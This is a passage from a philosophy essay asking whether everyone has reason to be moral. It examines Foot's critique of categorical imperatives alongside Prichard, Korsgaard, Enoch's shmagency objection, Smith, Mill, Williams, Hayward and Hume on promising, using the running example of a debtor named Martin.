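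This almost directly contradicts Foot's guess, and Kant had little more evidence than she did, since he appealed only to "the most common observation". Stories of sacrifice plausibly stir children more than lessons about the usefulness of a good name. But Kant was contrasting people who expect some benefit with people who expect none, and a man who risks his life for a friend he loves expects none either. Children admire him too, so they may be responding to unselfishness rather than to duty. Wanting to be like a hero also doesn't show that someone would hand over two hundred pounds.

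### Prichard's dilemma

H. A. Prichard agreed with Kant that it is no use offering advantages to someone who doubts his duty. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he described how the doubt arises. People grow up accepting various obligations, come to find them irksome, and wonder whether they have been under an illusion and might as well have a good time. They then ask for proof that they really ought to fulfil these obligations. Prichard thought that moral philosophy, as usually understood, was a mistaken attempt to supply this proof.

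Prichard could find only two kinds of answer. One is that people will be happier if they do their duty. This may persuade someone who wonders why he should keep an engagement at his own expense, but Prichard objected that it "only makes us want to keep" such engagements and does not show that we ought to. The other is that the act produces something good or is good in itself. Prichard replied that people who think they ought to pay their debts do not think so because payment will make the creditor more comfortable. He also held that to call an act good in itself is to praise its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the praise assumes that the act was already a duty. If the motive is something like a desire to help a friend, the act may be admirable, but the desire does not show that anyone *ought* to do it.

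Later philosophers have drawn from this a dilemma for anyone who tries to answer "Why be moral?" The answer can be that the act is right, which the sceptic has already heard and set aside, or that it brings some further benefit, which is the wrong reason for a moral person to act on. Dieter Birnbacher states the problem with the second answer differently in Himmelmann and Louden's collection, where he argues that non-moral reasons will persuade only people who already value morality. That seems too strong, because threats also persuade people who don't. Prichard's own example is a man who pays his bills from fear of the county court. Prichard thought that this man had done what he ought, though not *as* he ought.

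Prichard compared someone who doubts an obligation to someone who begins to wonder whether seven fours are twenty-eight. A general theory of knowledge will not help, and the only remedy is to do the sum again. Similarly, someone who doubts that he ought to pay a debt should put himself in the situation, in imagination if necessary, and look again. He may have overlooked a fact. I can fairly ask why I should give a man a present if I have forgotten that he did me a kindness. But once the doubter knows all the relevant facts, Prichard held, the obligation is self-evident and requires no proof.

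This is good advice for someone who is unsure what he owes. But Martin has no doubt that he ought to pay, and going over the facts again will only lead him to the same conclusion. Prichard thought there could be no such person, because anyone who feels an obligation is already moved towards meeting it. He would have to say that Martin does not really see that he ought to pay and is only repeating the words. This might be true of some people who talk like Martin, but Prichard gave no argument that it must be true of all of them.

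Peter Schaber defends a similar position in the same collection as Birnbacher. He argues that whatever justifies a moral principle is also the reason to follow it, so nobody can sensibly accept the justification and then ask for a reason. Foot would disagree, because on her view the harm that cheats do could justify a rule against cheating without giving someone who does not care about the harm a reason to follow it.

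### Is concern for other people the wrong reason?

Prichard's dilemma seems to threaten Foot as well as people who recommend morality for its rewards, because she too ties a person's moral reasons to what that person wants. Suppose the friend tells Martin that the colleague will be stranded without the money, hoping that Martin cares. The friend may seem to be offering Martin something Martin wants in return for paying.

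But it matters what Martin wants. If he repays the money so that the colleague will recommend him for a job, he has an ulterior motive, and he would be just as content to get the recommendation and keep the money. If he repays it because he wants the colleague's needs to be met, he is not using the colleague to get something else. Foot had made the same point about charity, and Prichard largely agreed. He thought acts of gratitude, affection and public spirit were good in themselves, and that the best people act both from such desires and from a sense of duty.

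Prichard denied only that such desires can create an obligation. This is a good objection to anyone who says that Martin ought to pay *because* he cares about his colleague. Foot used Martin's desires only to explain whether he has a reason to pay, so her position can survive Prichard's dilemma, although she can offer no reason to a man with no relevant desires. Prichard could only advise such a man to look again.

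### Korsgaard's normative question

Christine Korsgaard thinks Prichard misunderstood the sceptic. In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) agrees that people ask "Why should I be moral?" when morality demands something hard, but denies that they must be asking what they will get out of it. Even people convinced that an act's being right is reason enough to do it may want "an account of rightness that this conviction will survive".

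Korsgaard gives the example of the eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville, who suggested that politicians had invented virtue to keep their human cattle in line. This could reasonably explain why people follow moral rules, but nobody who believed it would give up what they most wanted just because a politician had once found the rules convenient. So it is not enough to explain why people feel bound by morality. Korsgaard's "normative question" is what *justifies* the claims morality makes on us, and it is asked by the person who has to meet them.

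Her question fits the people Foot described, who suspect that someone is tricking them. They want to know that their honesty does not depend on their being fooled, and they are not asking for a reward for being honest.

Still, Kant, Prichard and Korsgaard all think that people begin to doubt morality when it requires them to give something up, and this should worry Foot. Kant described a tendency to quibble with the strict laws of duty to make them suit our wishes better. If Martin started asking questions because he would rather keep the money, a less mysterious account of promises may not stop him. Foot could answer that people start asking because they don't want to make the sacrifice, but remain unsatisfied because the reasons they hear are mysterious.

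Another of Korsgaard's examples suggests how someone might answer the normative question without giving people the wrong motive. A philosophy department requires its students to take a logic course. A student may take it because she sees the point of it, because she is afraid of losing her degree, or simply because it is required. Korsgaard thinks the last motive is perfectly proper. The student can also ask what entitles the department to require anything of her, and learn that it has authority over her partly because it can refuse her a degree. She does not then have to take the course out of fear. Similarly, a debtor could find out what gives morality its authority and go on paying his debts because he owes them. Korsgaard uses the example to explain why Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf thought obligations need a lawgiver with the power to punish, but it also shows that Prichard's two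 options are not the only ones.

She does not think moral realists can answer the question. Stern quotes her complaint that a realist can only say it is *true* that you ought to do this. That may help someone who doubts whether morality requires the act, but not someone who doubts whether moral requirements have any authority. She adds that if their authority is a fact outside a person's will, we can always imagine someone who is indifferent to it, which makes it doubtful that the fact binds that person.

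The first complaint is fair against a realist who only repeats that breaking promises is wrong. But Scanlon says that the colleague's need is a *reason* for Martin to pay, and if Martin replies "But must I?", it is hard to tell what else he is asking for. The second complaint is weaker. Korsgaard had already shown how to answer it when she argued against Williams that a person who is indifferent to a reason may not be fully rational, and realists can say the same.

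### From being an agent to being moral

Korsgaard's own answer starts from the fact that people can reflect on what they are about to do. A hungry dog goes for the food, whereas a person can stand back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She thinks that this ability gives us a kind of authority over ourselves, and that moral laws are laws of our own will. Her argument goes roughly like this:

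1. People need reasons in order to decide which impulses to act on, and they get them from some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a friend or a scientist.
2. They could give up any one of these identities, but they need some identity to have any reasons at all. They have this need because they are human, so if they value any of their identities they must also value their own humanity.
3. Reasons are public by nature, which means that one person's reasons must be able to count for other people too. So people who value their own humanity must value everyone else's.

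If this argument works, Martin cannot act for reasons of his own while giving his colleague's needs no weight. Just by asking why he should pay, he would show that he is the kind of being who has to accept the answer. Stern compares this with the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, which people already rely on when they wonder whether to accept it.

The step to other people's humanity is the hardest to accept. Korsgaard defends it by adapting Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible, and claims that nobody could communicate a private reason. But two chess players can understand each other's reasons for wanting to win without either taking the other's as a reason to lose. Martin can likewise understand why his colleague wants the money. David Sussman, another contributor to Himmelmann and Louden's book, has a different worry. He suspects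 that people who lived by impersonal reasons that anyone could share would be left with no character they could recognise as their own.

Several realists have raised Prichard's objection against Korsgaard. Stern reports that Thomas Nagel accused her of coming close to an "egoist answer to egoism" and thought she risked "cheapening the motive" of moral action. Charles Larmore holds that taking up the moral point of view means seeing another person's good as "a reason that speaks for itself", which needs no support from an interest in our own freedom.

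Korsgaard could reply, as with the logic course, that she is explaining where morality gets its authority, and that honest people need not think about her theory when they pay their debts. But she also says that a good answer must show that doing wrong can be as bad as death, and that for most people only losing their identity could be that bad. This sounds much like a warning about what will happen to Martin if he keeps the money.

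Eric Watkins and William FitzPatrick raise an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. They say that enslaving a woman is wrong because of her dignity as a rational being, and that an explanation based on what the slave owner must do to exercise his own will is about the wrong person. This seems right, because undermining his own agency does not seem to be how Martin wronged his colleague.

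### Why should anyone be an agent?

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) contains the best-known objection to "constitutivist" theories like Korsgaard's, which look for standards that are part of what it is to be an agent. Even if she is right that nobody counts as an agent without a commitment to morality, Martin could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being as similar to an agent as possible but without that commitment. He could add that he does not mind if the friend refuses to call what he does with the money an "action". People who ignore the rules of chess are not playing chess, but this gives them a reason to follow the rules only if they have a reason to play. In a passage that Stern quotes, Enoch adds that Martin's reasons to be moral surely do not become stronger when he learns that his immoral movements would not count as actions.

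Defenders of constitutivism often answer that people can give up chess but not agency, since only agents can ask "Why should I be an agent?" This may be true, but it does not follow that people have a reason to meet the standards of agency. A prisoner forced to play chess can still ask why he should try to win. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks Enoch's objection has less force than people suppose, because philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of these standards comes from.

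Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, replies that being an agent could give people reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. People who are allergic to nuts have an excellent reason to avoid them, even though nobody has a reason to be allergic. So constitutivists do not have to show that Martin has a reason to be an agent, and Enoch's question does not defeat their view.

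Korsgaard's argument depends on what "agent" means. Martin makes plans, compares his options and carries out his decisions, and keeping the money is plainly something he *does*. If this is enough to make him an agent, then agents can cheat. If an agent must also respect other people, then Martin is not one, or not fully, and he seems to manage quite well anyway. Korsgaard needs a sense of "agent" in which Martin cannot help being one and no agent can consistently cheat, but she has no such sense without the claim that reasons are public.

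### Doubts from inside morality

Stern thinks that Korsgaard invites Prichard's objection by making her sceptic sound like someone who wants a motive, and that she could avoid it by learning from Kant. On his reading, the sceptic in the last part of the *Groundwork* already tries to live morally but cannot understand how morality is possible. Such a person may wonder how the thought of duty can move creatures who act on their feelings, or whether people are free to do what they ought. In 1783 Kant had reviewed a book by Johann Heinrich Schulz, who denied free will and so, in Kant's opinion, turned human conduct into a "puppet show".

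On Stern's reading, Kant is also puzzled by the word "must". A hypothetical "must" is necessary because of an aim the person has, but "You must not lie" depends on no aim, so it is hard to see what makes it necessary. Kant's solution was to compare human beings with a being that has a "holy" will, which does what is right without any temptation to do otherwise. Such a being would experience nothing as a command. Human beings belong to the world of the senses as well as the world of reason, and what their reason wills seems to them something they *ought* to do because their desires resist it. Stern concludes that Kant was a realist about what is right, but thought that it becomes an obligation only for beings who are divided in this way.

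This would explain how there can be moral commands without a commander, which Anscombe thought impossible. But people are divided in other ways too. A man on a diet feels he must not have cake, and his "must" depends entirely on wanting to lose weight. To show that the moral "must" is different, Kant had to add that the rational self is the true self and has a higher value. Someone who doubts that morality has unconditional authority will probably doubt this as well.

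Stern suggests that Korsgaard's normative question could likewise come from people who accept their obligations and want to understand them. An explanation would not give these people the wrong motive for paying their debts, since they were going to pay them anyway. Foot's argument is partly about such people, because only those who have some trust in morality can lose it. The suggestion is less convincing as an interpretation of Korsgaard, because she imagines someone facing a hard demand who asks "must I really do this?", and that sounds more like reluctance than curiosity. Stern does not insist that she meant it his way, and he leaves open whether, if she did, her answer would be better than the realists'.

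### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith has tried two ways of showing that everyone has moral reasons. He first argued, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would end up with the same basic desires, and he was optimistic that they would. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains why he gave this argument up. Every *possible* rational being would have to agree, because actual people might all just happen to want the same thing, such as pleasure. Smith had expected moral argument to bring about this agreement, but it can't do so without good premises.

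Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent at their work and consider each other's premises carefully, yet Shinger concludes that people should produce as much good as possible and Shcanlon rejects this. Smith would like to say that the ideal reasoner is whichever of them started from true moral premises, but he cannot, because his theory used the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish the moral truths. He admits that some readers have understandably taken the book to support error theory.

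Smith used to think that philosophers who disagreed with his analysis of moral concepts must be wrong about their own concepts. He now allows that everyday moral thinking may be more varied than he imagined. If it is, error theorists will find it harder to show that people who call an act wrong always imply that everyone has a reason not to do it.

Smith's new argument borrows an idea from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, that some kinds of thing come with a standard for being good of that kind. A good parasite, for instance, is good at living off its host. Agents form beliefs and use them to get what they want, so they too can be better or worse as agents. He thinks an ideal agent would do what he has most reason to do in almost any circumstances, not just by luck.

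An agent may fail to get what he wants because his desires change, so that what he does today ruins his plans for tomorrow, or because other agents get in his way. If an ideal agent is simply well informed and self-controlled, with desires that fit together, he is safe from other people only if their desires happen to suit his, or if he is stronger than they are or lives apart from them. But if all ideal agents want everyone to be able to pursue their aims, and want not to interfere with anyone, each of them is much more secure. Smith concludes that these two desires are part of what makes an agent ideal. He also holds that people have reason to do whatever ideal versions of themselves would want them to do. It follows that everyone has a reason to help other people and not to interfere with them, whatever they actually want, but may otherwise live as they please.

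On this theory Martin presumably has a reason to pay, because his colleague needs the money to carry out his plans. But Smith concedes that his argument leaves the content and weight of such reasons "extremely vague", and suggests that people may have to agree on social rules to make them more definite. He also postpones the argument that his account of an ideal agent is the best one.

A bigger problem is that Martin is more secure when *other people* want not to interfere with him. His own desire not to interfere with them does not protect him, and on Friday it would cost him two hundred pounds. Smith deals with this by stipulating that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. This has some merit, since the standard for being a good agent should be the same for everyone, and if Martin's ideal self could do without these desires, so could everybody else's. But a good parasite does not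 have to care whether other parasites get enough to eat. Smith needs to explain why a good agent has to care about other agents, and asking "What if everyone behaved like you?" is unlikely to be enough, because Martin has probably already considered that question.

Not everyone has a reason to be a good example of their kind. A clumsy burglar who would do well to give up burglary has no reason to become a better burglar. Smith can reply that nobody gives up being an agent, and that a person's reasons simply are what their ideal self would advise. Martin might still ask why he should take advice from someone who wants such different things.

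### Does the mystery go away?

Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, thinks that Korsgaard leaves part of the mystery unexplained. She explains why reasons sometimes fail to move people by pointing to things like grief, rage and illness, but when reasons succeed, she says only that the person is rational. Russell compares this to explaining that a piece of wood didn't catch fire because it was damp, without explaining how flames make dry wood burn. He concludes that until Kantians explain how reason alone gets anyone to act, its power to do so "remains a metaphysical mystery". Smith has less trouble here because his ideal agents act on desires in the ordinary way, but he must show that those desires give reasons to people who do not have them.

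So theories of agency only move the mystery. Their advantage is that they start from familiar things like reflecting, planning and getting what one wants, and need no special moral facts with authority over us. But they must still derive what Martin owes his colleague from what he needs in order to act. Korsgaard does this by treating all reasons as public, and Smith by supposing that ideal agents deal only with one another. A sceptic will ask how these steps give morality its authority. This is some progress, because people can test claims about public reasons or ideal agents by argument, which is hard to do with an emphatic "must". But unless one of these steps can be justified, a friend who tells Martin that he is being irrational cannot show him where he has gone wrong.

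## Is a morality that rests on what people care about too fragile?

Korsgaard and Smith have trouble showing that Martin has made a mistake, but Foot may seem to have a worse problem. If moral reasons depend on what people care about, those reasons can disappear when people stop caring. Foot expected readers to call her view "totally destructive of morality". In the second half of her 1972 paper, she described a good person who accepts no categorical imperatives.

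### Charity and self-love

A guest who answers an invitation correctly has done all that etiquette requires, whatever his motive. Morality also concerns motives. Foot agreed with Kant that a man who gives alms to win praise is not charitable, and that someone who is honest only because it pays lacks the virtue of honesty. Kant concluded that a good person acts out of respect for the moral law. Foot thought Kant overlooked other possibilities because he believed that people who act from any other motive are seeking their own pleasure or happiness. In his early lectures, Kant even suggested that without categorical imperatives the rule about lying would be "If it harms thee to lie do not lie".

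In the 1971 version, Foot conceded that Kant would win this argument if his psychology were right. Nobody who wanted only pleasure and freedom from pain would submit to torture rather than betray a friend. But people seem to want other things too. A mother who wants her son to come home safely from a war would refuse a drug that merely made her believe he was safe. She would be pleased if he came home, but only because she wanted him to be safe.

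Charity is Foot's easiest case. A charitable man wants the good of others, not the satisfying role of a helper. Charity also aims at their good, so it is no accident that his desire leads him to do what charity requires. A shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of his reputation will cheat a tourist he never expects to see again, but someone who cares about the tourist has no such motive to cheat.

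### The harder case of justice

Justice has no single aim comparable to charity's aim, the good of others. Wanting people to be well off can even be a reason to act unjustly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of stealing from the rich to help the poor, which might do more good than harm but still be unjust.

Foot answered that just people care about several things. They may love truth and liberty, and want everyone to receive a certain minimum of respect. They may also care about the weak and believe that rules of justice protect them. Someone who is honest for reasons like these is not using honesty to get ahead.

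The remaining case is the rare honest act that seems to benefit nobody. Suppose the colleague who lent the two hundred pounds has died, his only heir is a rich cousin who would never notice the money, and nobody else knows about the loan. Foot thought that an honest debtor could still have a reason to pay, because "he wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbors" and does not like to lie and conceal. He can't live that way while hiding a debt from them. This is different from wanting to protect his image, since he could do that by keeping quiet.

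This makes an honest person believable, but it doesn't explain why justice should outweigh everything else such a person wants. A businessman may sincerely want to live openly but want even more to save his firm by hiding its losses. Foot could partly answer that she was not recommending that people be honest whenever they feel like it, and she pointed out that most aims worth having require people to go against their inclinations. But the businessman has two lasting aims and cares more about the firm. Foot can say that he isn't a very honest man, whereas a Kantian can also say that he had more reason to tell the truth than to hide the losses.

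Justice is somewhat less fragile because it rests on several concerns. Someone who has grown tired of his neighbours may still hate lying, and someone who no longer minds lying may still be unable to stand bullying. Charity rests only on wanting other people to be well off, so someone who stops wanting that loses it entirely.

### An army of volunteers

Kant thought it conceited to regard ourselves as volunteers in the army of duty. Foot replied that she saw moral people in exactly this way, as volunteers who care about suffering and injustice and join with others who do. She took Kant to be warning us not to suppose that our concern for others could never fail, or that we need no self-discipline while it lasts, and she denied supposing either. She accepted that her desires might change, but she had given up trying to guard against this by telling herself that she would still be under orders.

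Foot thought that people found this hardest to accept. They worry that other people will stop caring, and perhaps even more that they themselves will, so they want to make sure they are "stuck with the idea of acting morally" whatever they come to care about. The categorical imperative seems to give them some control. But telling yourself today that duty will still bind you in ten years does not make you obey it then, since you may no longer care what binds you. Someone who fears becoming stingy would do better to set up a standing order to a charity.

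Foot's example of people who managed without this reassurance was the citizens of Leningrad during the siege. German forces cut the city off from September 1941 to January 1944, and hundreds of thousands of people died, mostly of hunger. The citizens depended on one another's loyalty, which any of them might have lacked, but as far as Foot knew, this thought did not trouble them. She suggested that we too might worry less about people deserting morality, and have less reason to worry, if people thought of themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

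The point behind the example is correct. Something that might not have existed may still be very strong. Two old friends who might easily never have met can still rely on each other. To find out how reliable people's concern for one another is, we have to look at how they behave under strain. We learn nothing about its reliability from the fact that they could have been born without it.

Leningrad, though, is poor evidence about how people behave under strain. Surrender offered the citizens little hope of safety, and the Soviet authorities punished disloyalty severely, so many people had reasons to hold out besides devotion. Some stole food from their starving neighbours. Krishna (2020), in *Volunteers and Conscripts*, refers readers to Alexis Peri's study of diaries from the siege. Foot also did not show that the defenders thought of themselves as volunteers. Many were soldiers under orders,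 and others may well have believed that they had an absolute duty to their country, the kind of belief she wanted to do without.

### What a morality without fictions would lose

Krishna asks whether such a contingent system would deserve to be called a morality, and how serious its costs would be. The American philosopher William Frankena apparently thought it would not deserve the name, since he called an article about Foot "The Philosopher's Attack on Morality". Foot replied in *A Reply to Professor Frankena* (1975), where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she described her conception of morality as "defictionalized". She wanted to remove the fiction of an "ought" that does not belong to any institution, practice or person's point of view. People could still teach their children not to lie, help strangers and call cheats dishonest, because none of this requires such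 an "ought".

In 1971 Foot had been willing to give up more. She imagined people who share an aim, such as preventing war. They tell one another what they should do without having to keep adding "because we want peace". If a shopkeeper's business gets in their way, they may try to persuade him to move, but they do not say he *should* move, since he does not share their aim. Foot thought moral people could talk in the same way and lose only one of their many ways to express hostility to outsiders.

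That would be a bigger loss than she allowed. When the colleague tells Martin he should have paid, the colleague is making a complaint and hopes other people will agree with it. If "should" applied only to people who care about honesty, Martin could reject the complaint by saying he doesn't care about it. Foot left the suggestion out of the 1972 version.

Some critics say that Foot's view leaves morality defenceless, since people without the right desires have no reason to be moral or to acquire those desires. The claim about acquiring desires goes too far, because Foot held that self-interest gives everyone reasons, and a lonely man may have an excellent reason to take more interest in his neighbours. People who already care also have reason to keep their concern alive, for example by visiting an elderly aunt before they forget what she is like.

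### Mill on what moves people to do their duty

A century earlier, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) whether people would behave worse if they thought of duty as something in their own minds. He was defending the theory that acts are right if they promote the general happiness, and he wanted to know what could move anyone to follow it. He distinguished external sanctions, such as the fear of displeasing God or other people, from the internal sanction, the pain we feel when we go against our duty. He wrote that the binding force of morality consists in "a mass of feeling which must be broken through" before we can do wrong. He thought this feeling seems mystical because so much else is mixed with it, including sympathy, fear, religious feeling and memories of childhood.

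Mill argued that whatever people believe about the source of duty, their own feelings move them to act, in proportion to the strength of those feelings. He was replying to the view, held by many people, that someone who believes duty is an objective reality will be more obedient to it than someone who locates it in the human mind. He compared belief in objective duty with belief in God. Nobody is more certain that duty is objective than religious people are that God exists, but apart from hopes of heaven and fears of hell, their belief affects their conduct only in proportion to their religious feeling.

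A person who thinks conscience is only a feeling may conclude that he can ignore it or try to get rid of it when it becomes inconvenient. Mill answered that people who believe in objective duty do this too. Moralists of every school complain about how easily people silence their consciences, and people who have never heard of utilitarianism ask "Need I obey my conscience?" as often as its supporters do.

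Mill's argument is weaker than it looks. Even if beliefs move people only through their feelings, beliefs can change those feelings. A man who is furious with his brother for stealing his watch will calm down when he finds it in his own coat. Similarly, losing a belief in objective duty may weaken someone's conscience. Believers also silence their consciences, so the belief is not enough to keep people honest, but it may still help, and Mill did not say how he knew that believers ask his question as often as non-believers. His argument is more convincing in Martin's case, because telling Martin that the wrongness of cheating is an objective reality seems unlikely to make much difference.

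Mill worried more that moral feelings might not survive critical thinking. He believed that people acquire these feelings, and that a strict upbringing can give almost anything, however absurd or harmful, the authority of conscience. As people learn to think critically, wholly artificial feelings give way to "the dissolving force of analysis". A woman whose teachers made her feel guilty about writing with her left hand will probably get over it once she asks what harm it does. Mill had to explain why she would not get over her guilt about lying in the same way.

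Mill answered that concern for others has a natural basis in the desire to live in unity with them. People grow up in societies and can hardly imagine themselves outside one. When they work together, they come to regard one another's interests as their own for a time, and people who live together as equals have to take everyone's interests into account. Everybody also gains when other people have this concern, so even those who lack it have a motive to encourage it in others. Mill thought that education could make this concern as powerful as a religion, and feared that it might then threaten individual freedom.

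Yet Mill admitted that in most people this concern is much weaker than their selfish feelings, and is often missing altogether. Only external sanctions can influence people who lack it, though he added that they would be no more obedient to any other moral principle. A natural basis for morality is also less of a safeguard than he suggested. Jealousy is natural too, and understanding where it comes from seldom cures it, but few people think it is a good guide to conduct. Mill's better point was that people who care about others see this concern as something they would be worse off without, not as a superstition they were taught. If people still want to have a feeling after they understand it, analysis is less likely to weaken it, whether or not the feeling is natural.

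### Williams on transparency and confidence

Williams applied a similar test to a whole society's ethical life. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* he discussed the ideal of "transparency", that ethical institutions should not depend on people misunderstanding how they work. The theory he called "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, fails this test. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had suggested that an enlightened few might judge acts by their results while everyone else followed simpler rules without knowing the real justification for them. This arrangement works only as long as most people don't find out about it.

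If Foot is right, the official line about morality has the same weakness, because it encourages people to mistake a feeling that they *must* do something for a reason that everyone has. But if there is a categorical imperative, as Kantians think, people who believe in it have not misunderstood anything. So the test cannot show whether Foot or the Kantians are right. It is easier to pass for someone who claims less, since there is less for people to find out. If an honest debtor learns that his parents trained him to keep his promises because people need to rely on one another, he has no cause to feel cheated.

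Not everyone would accept the test. William James, whom Krishna quotes, mocked people who would rather go without belief forever than believe a lie, and said this only showed their horror of becoming a dupe. Whether a society should leave alone an illusion that keeps people honest may be a serious question. But someone who has already seen through the illusion can't go on believing it just because the belief is useful.

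Williams hoped that people who gave up looking for a proof of morality could have what he called confidence. A confident person can act on her convictions without being certain of them and without feeling that she is pretending, even if she knows that other societies live differently and that she has no argument that would convert all of them. Williams thought that confidence depends largely on upbringing, institutions and public discussion, so people cannot simply decide to have it, and philosophers cannot supply it by themselves. He did not think all confidence was worth having, since a government can produce it by stopping people from asking questions. Thomas describes Williams's ideal as a commitment to truthfulness together with "a critically reflective confidence in our form of ethical life".

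Williams also doubted that a proof would protect anyone. He asked what a professor's justification of morality would do "when they break down the door, smash his spectacles, take him away". The professor could reply that he wrote for the neighbours, who have to decide whether to hide him, and never expected to convince the men at the door. Williams would have agreed that the neighbours matter most, but he doubted that they would need a theory. As Thomas explains, he thought that ethically mature people have in mind an idea of someone they respect, and would be ashamed to fall short of the standards they share with that person.

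### Hayward's moral objection to realism

People who base morality on human concerns are usually accused of making it depend on the wrong thing. Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, brings this charge against realists instead. His main target is the kind of realism defended by Parfit and Scanlon, which says that things matter because of "non-natural" facts. These facts have no effects, can't be discovered by observation, and don't depend on what anyone thinks. Hayward argues that such a realist has to accept, as Parfit did, that *if* there are no facts of this kind, nothing matters.

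According to Hayward, it can be immoral to accept a sentence of this form. A man may reasonably reconsider what he owes his partner if he finds out that she has been deceiving him for years, but if his commitment depends on her weight, he is a brute. Someone who says "If the Mets lose tonight, nothing matters" is only being dramatic, and it would be appalling to mean it. Hayward objects in the same way to Ivan Karamazov's belief that everything is permitted if God does not exist, because people would still have the same needs and pains. He thinks Parfit's sentence is no better. If an all-knowing oracle announced that there were no non-natural facts, the man's partner would be in just as much distress as before and he would have made her the same promises, so it would be a betrayal to give up his commitment to her because of this news.

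Realists often say that moral facts exist necessarily, so the oracle could never make this announcement. Hayward answers that we also judge people by their attitudes to impossible cases, since only a cruel person would be willing to torture a unicorn. Realists could also be wrong about these facts and might one day change their minds. He wants them to recognise now that changing their minds would be no excuse for abandoning anybody. The American philosopher David Lewis suggested that such realists would probably adopt some other theory of morality as second best. Hayward suspects that Lewis was right, but asks why realists believe in non-natural facts at all if morality doesn't need them.

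A better realist reply is that the fact that the man's partner matters may itself be one of these non-natural facts. Parfit's sentence would then mean little more than "if nothing mattered, nothing would matter", and nobody could call that a betrayal. Hayward objects that realists are not entitled to call their facts "mattering" until they have shown why anyone should care about them. Realists will think this gets things backwards, and it is hard to see how either side could persuade the other.

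As Hayward says, his argument does not show that there are no non-natural facts. It may be disloyal to believe that a friend stole money, but he may still have stolen it. The argument is most useful as a reply to people who say that morality is safe only if realism is true, because it suggests that a decent person would not let their morality depend on whether realism is true.

Fragility could also be a problem for Foot's view. On her view, if a man stops caring about his wife, he may no longer have a reason to comfort her, and that sounds at least as bad as losing the reason because of an oracle. But people who love someone usually want to help that person even if their love ends. A man in the early stages of dementia may arrange for his wife to have enough money after he no longer recognises her, because he wants her to be all right whatever happens to his feelings. So Foot's good person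 need not think of morality as something to drop when the feeling goes. Foot does have to accept that if the feeling went completely, the man might have no reason left to help his wife, although he would be heartless not to.

### When concern fades or does not reach far enough

In the *Groundwork*, Kant described a kind man whose own grief has ended his sympathy for other people, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's conduct had real moral worth only then. Foot could say that the man probably still wants other people to be well off, even if he feels nothing. This is plausible if his indifference lasts a month, but less so if it lasts ten years.

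If a man loses his sympathy for others, the belief that he has a duty to help them may keep him going, so two motives are safer than one. But respect for duty can also fade, and a grief deep enough to destroy his sympathy may destroy that respect too. Kant could promise only that the man would still have a reason to help, not that he would act on it. People who fear losing their concern for others can take more practical steps, such as telling their friends what they have promised to do and asking them to insist on it.

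A different problem is that people's concern may be secure but narrow. The army besieging Leningrad also relied on its soldiers' loyalty to one another. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot recalled that the news of the concentration camps had turned her towards moral philosophy. She could not accept theories on which an argument with a Nazi would end in a "stand-off" between attitudes. Her 1972 view avoids that result, since it makes the Nazi wrong whatever he feels, but as with Hitler's order, it may leave her unable to tell him that he has a reason to stop.

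Mill expected sympathy to spread as societies became more equal. He thought people could not live together without considering everyone's interests, except as masters and slaves. But societies with slaves have lasted for centuries. Krishna quotes Amia Srinivasan's remark that opponents of realism prefer to think of people as answerable "to each other". The idea is attractive, but slaveholders would not have counted the people they enslaved among those they had to answer to.

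Some narrow concern depends on factual mistakes, and Williams's account of reasons can handle those cases. Slaveholders often told themselves that the people they enslaved were contented, or hardly felt pain. A master who hated cruelty and believed this had a reason to free them, even if he could not see it, because he would have wanted to free them if he had known the truth. The same argument does not work on a master who knew that they suffered and did not mind. A realist can say that he had a reason to free them too. Even if that is true, he was not going to act on it while he cared so little, and the people he enslaved had to depend on their own resistance or on others who cared more than he did.

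## How do shared practices create requirements, and do they bind the free rider?

Most people repay strangers as well as friends, and they seldom do it out of affection. So honesty can't rest only on concern for particular people. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought honesty depends largely on practices, shared activities whose rules people teach, follow and enforce. He used promising to show how a practice can create requirements. He also described the hardest case for this account, a man who keeps the rules except when it is safe to break them.

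### Hume's puzzle about promises

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume asked what happens in people's minds when they promise. Martin gave himself a new obligation by saying a few words. He may have resolved to repay the money, but a resolution alone never obliges anyone. He need not have wanted to repay it, since people can promise to do things they openly dislike. Nor did he will the repayment itself, because the will affects only present actions, and Friday had not yet come. The only remaining possibility was that he willed the *obligation*, which Hume thought absurd. In Hume's view, an act is obligatory when people feel a certain kind of displeasure at someone's failing to do it, and nobody can create a feeling just by deciding that it should exist.

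Hume called this way of creating obligations "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations" imaginable. He compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ when a priest says certain words with the right intention. He found a mystery in morality long before Foot did. But he thought he could explain it, because he believed people had invented promises to deal with a practical problem.

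Hume illustrated the problem with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days. But they are not friends, and the second farmer knows that once the first has his harvest in, he will have no motive to return the favour. So the second farmer stays at home today, the first does the same tomorrow, and both lose their crops.

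Hume thought that telling the farmers to be less selfish would be useless, because only an all-powerful being could change human nature that much. But people can find a better way to get what they already want. They adopt the words "I promise", on the understanding that nobody will trust a person who says them and then fails to act. The first farmer now has a selfish motive to turn up on the second day. Friends can still do each other favours without promising, which is for people who expect something in return.

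A practice of keeping agreements can arise without anyone formally arranging it. Hume thought that even a little experience of living with others teaches people that they would all gain if they could rely on one another's word. Each person sees that the others have noticed this too, and begins to keep his agreements because he expects them to keep theirs.

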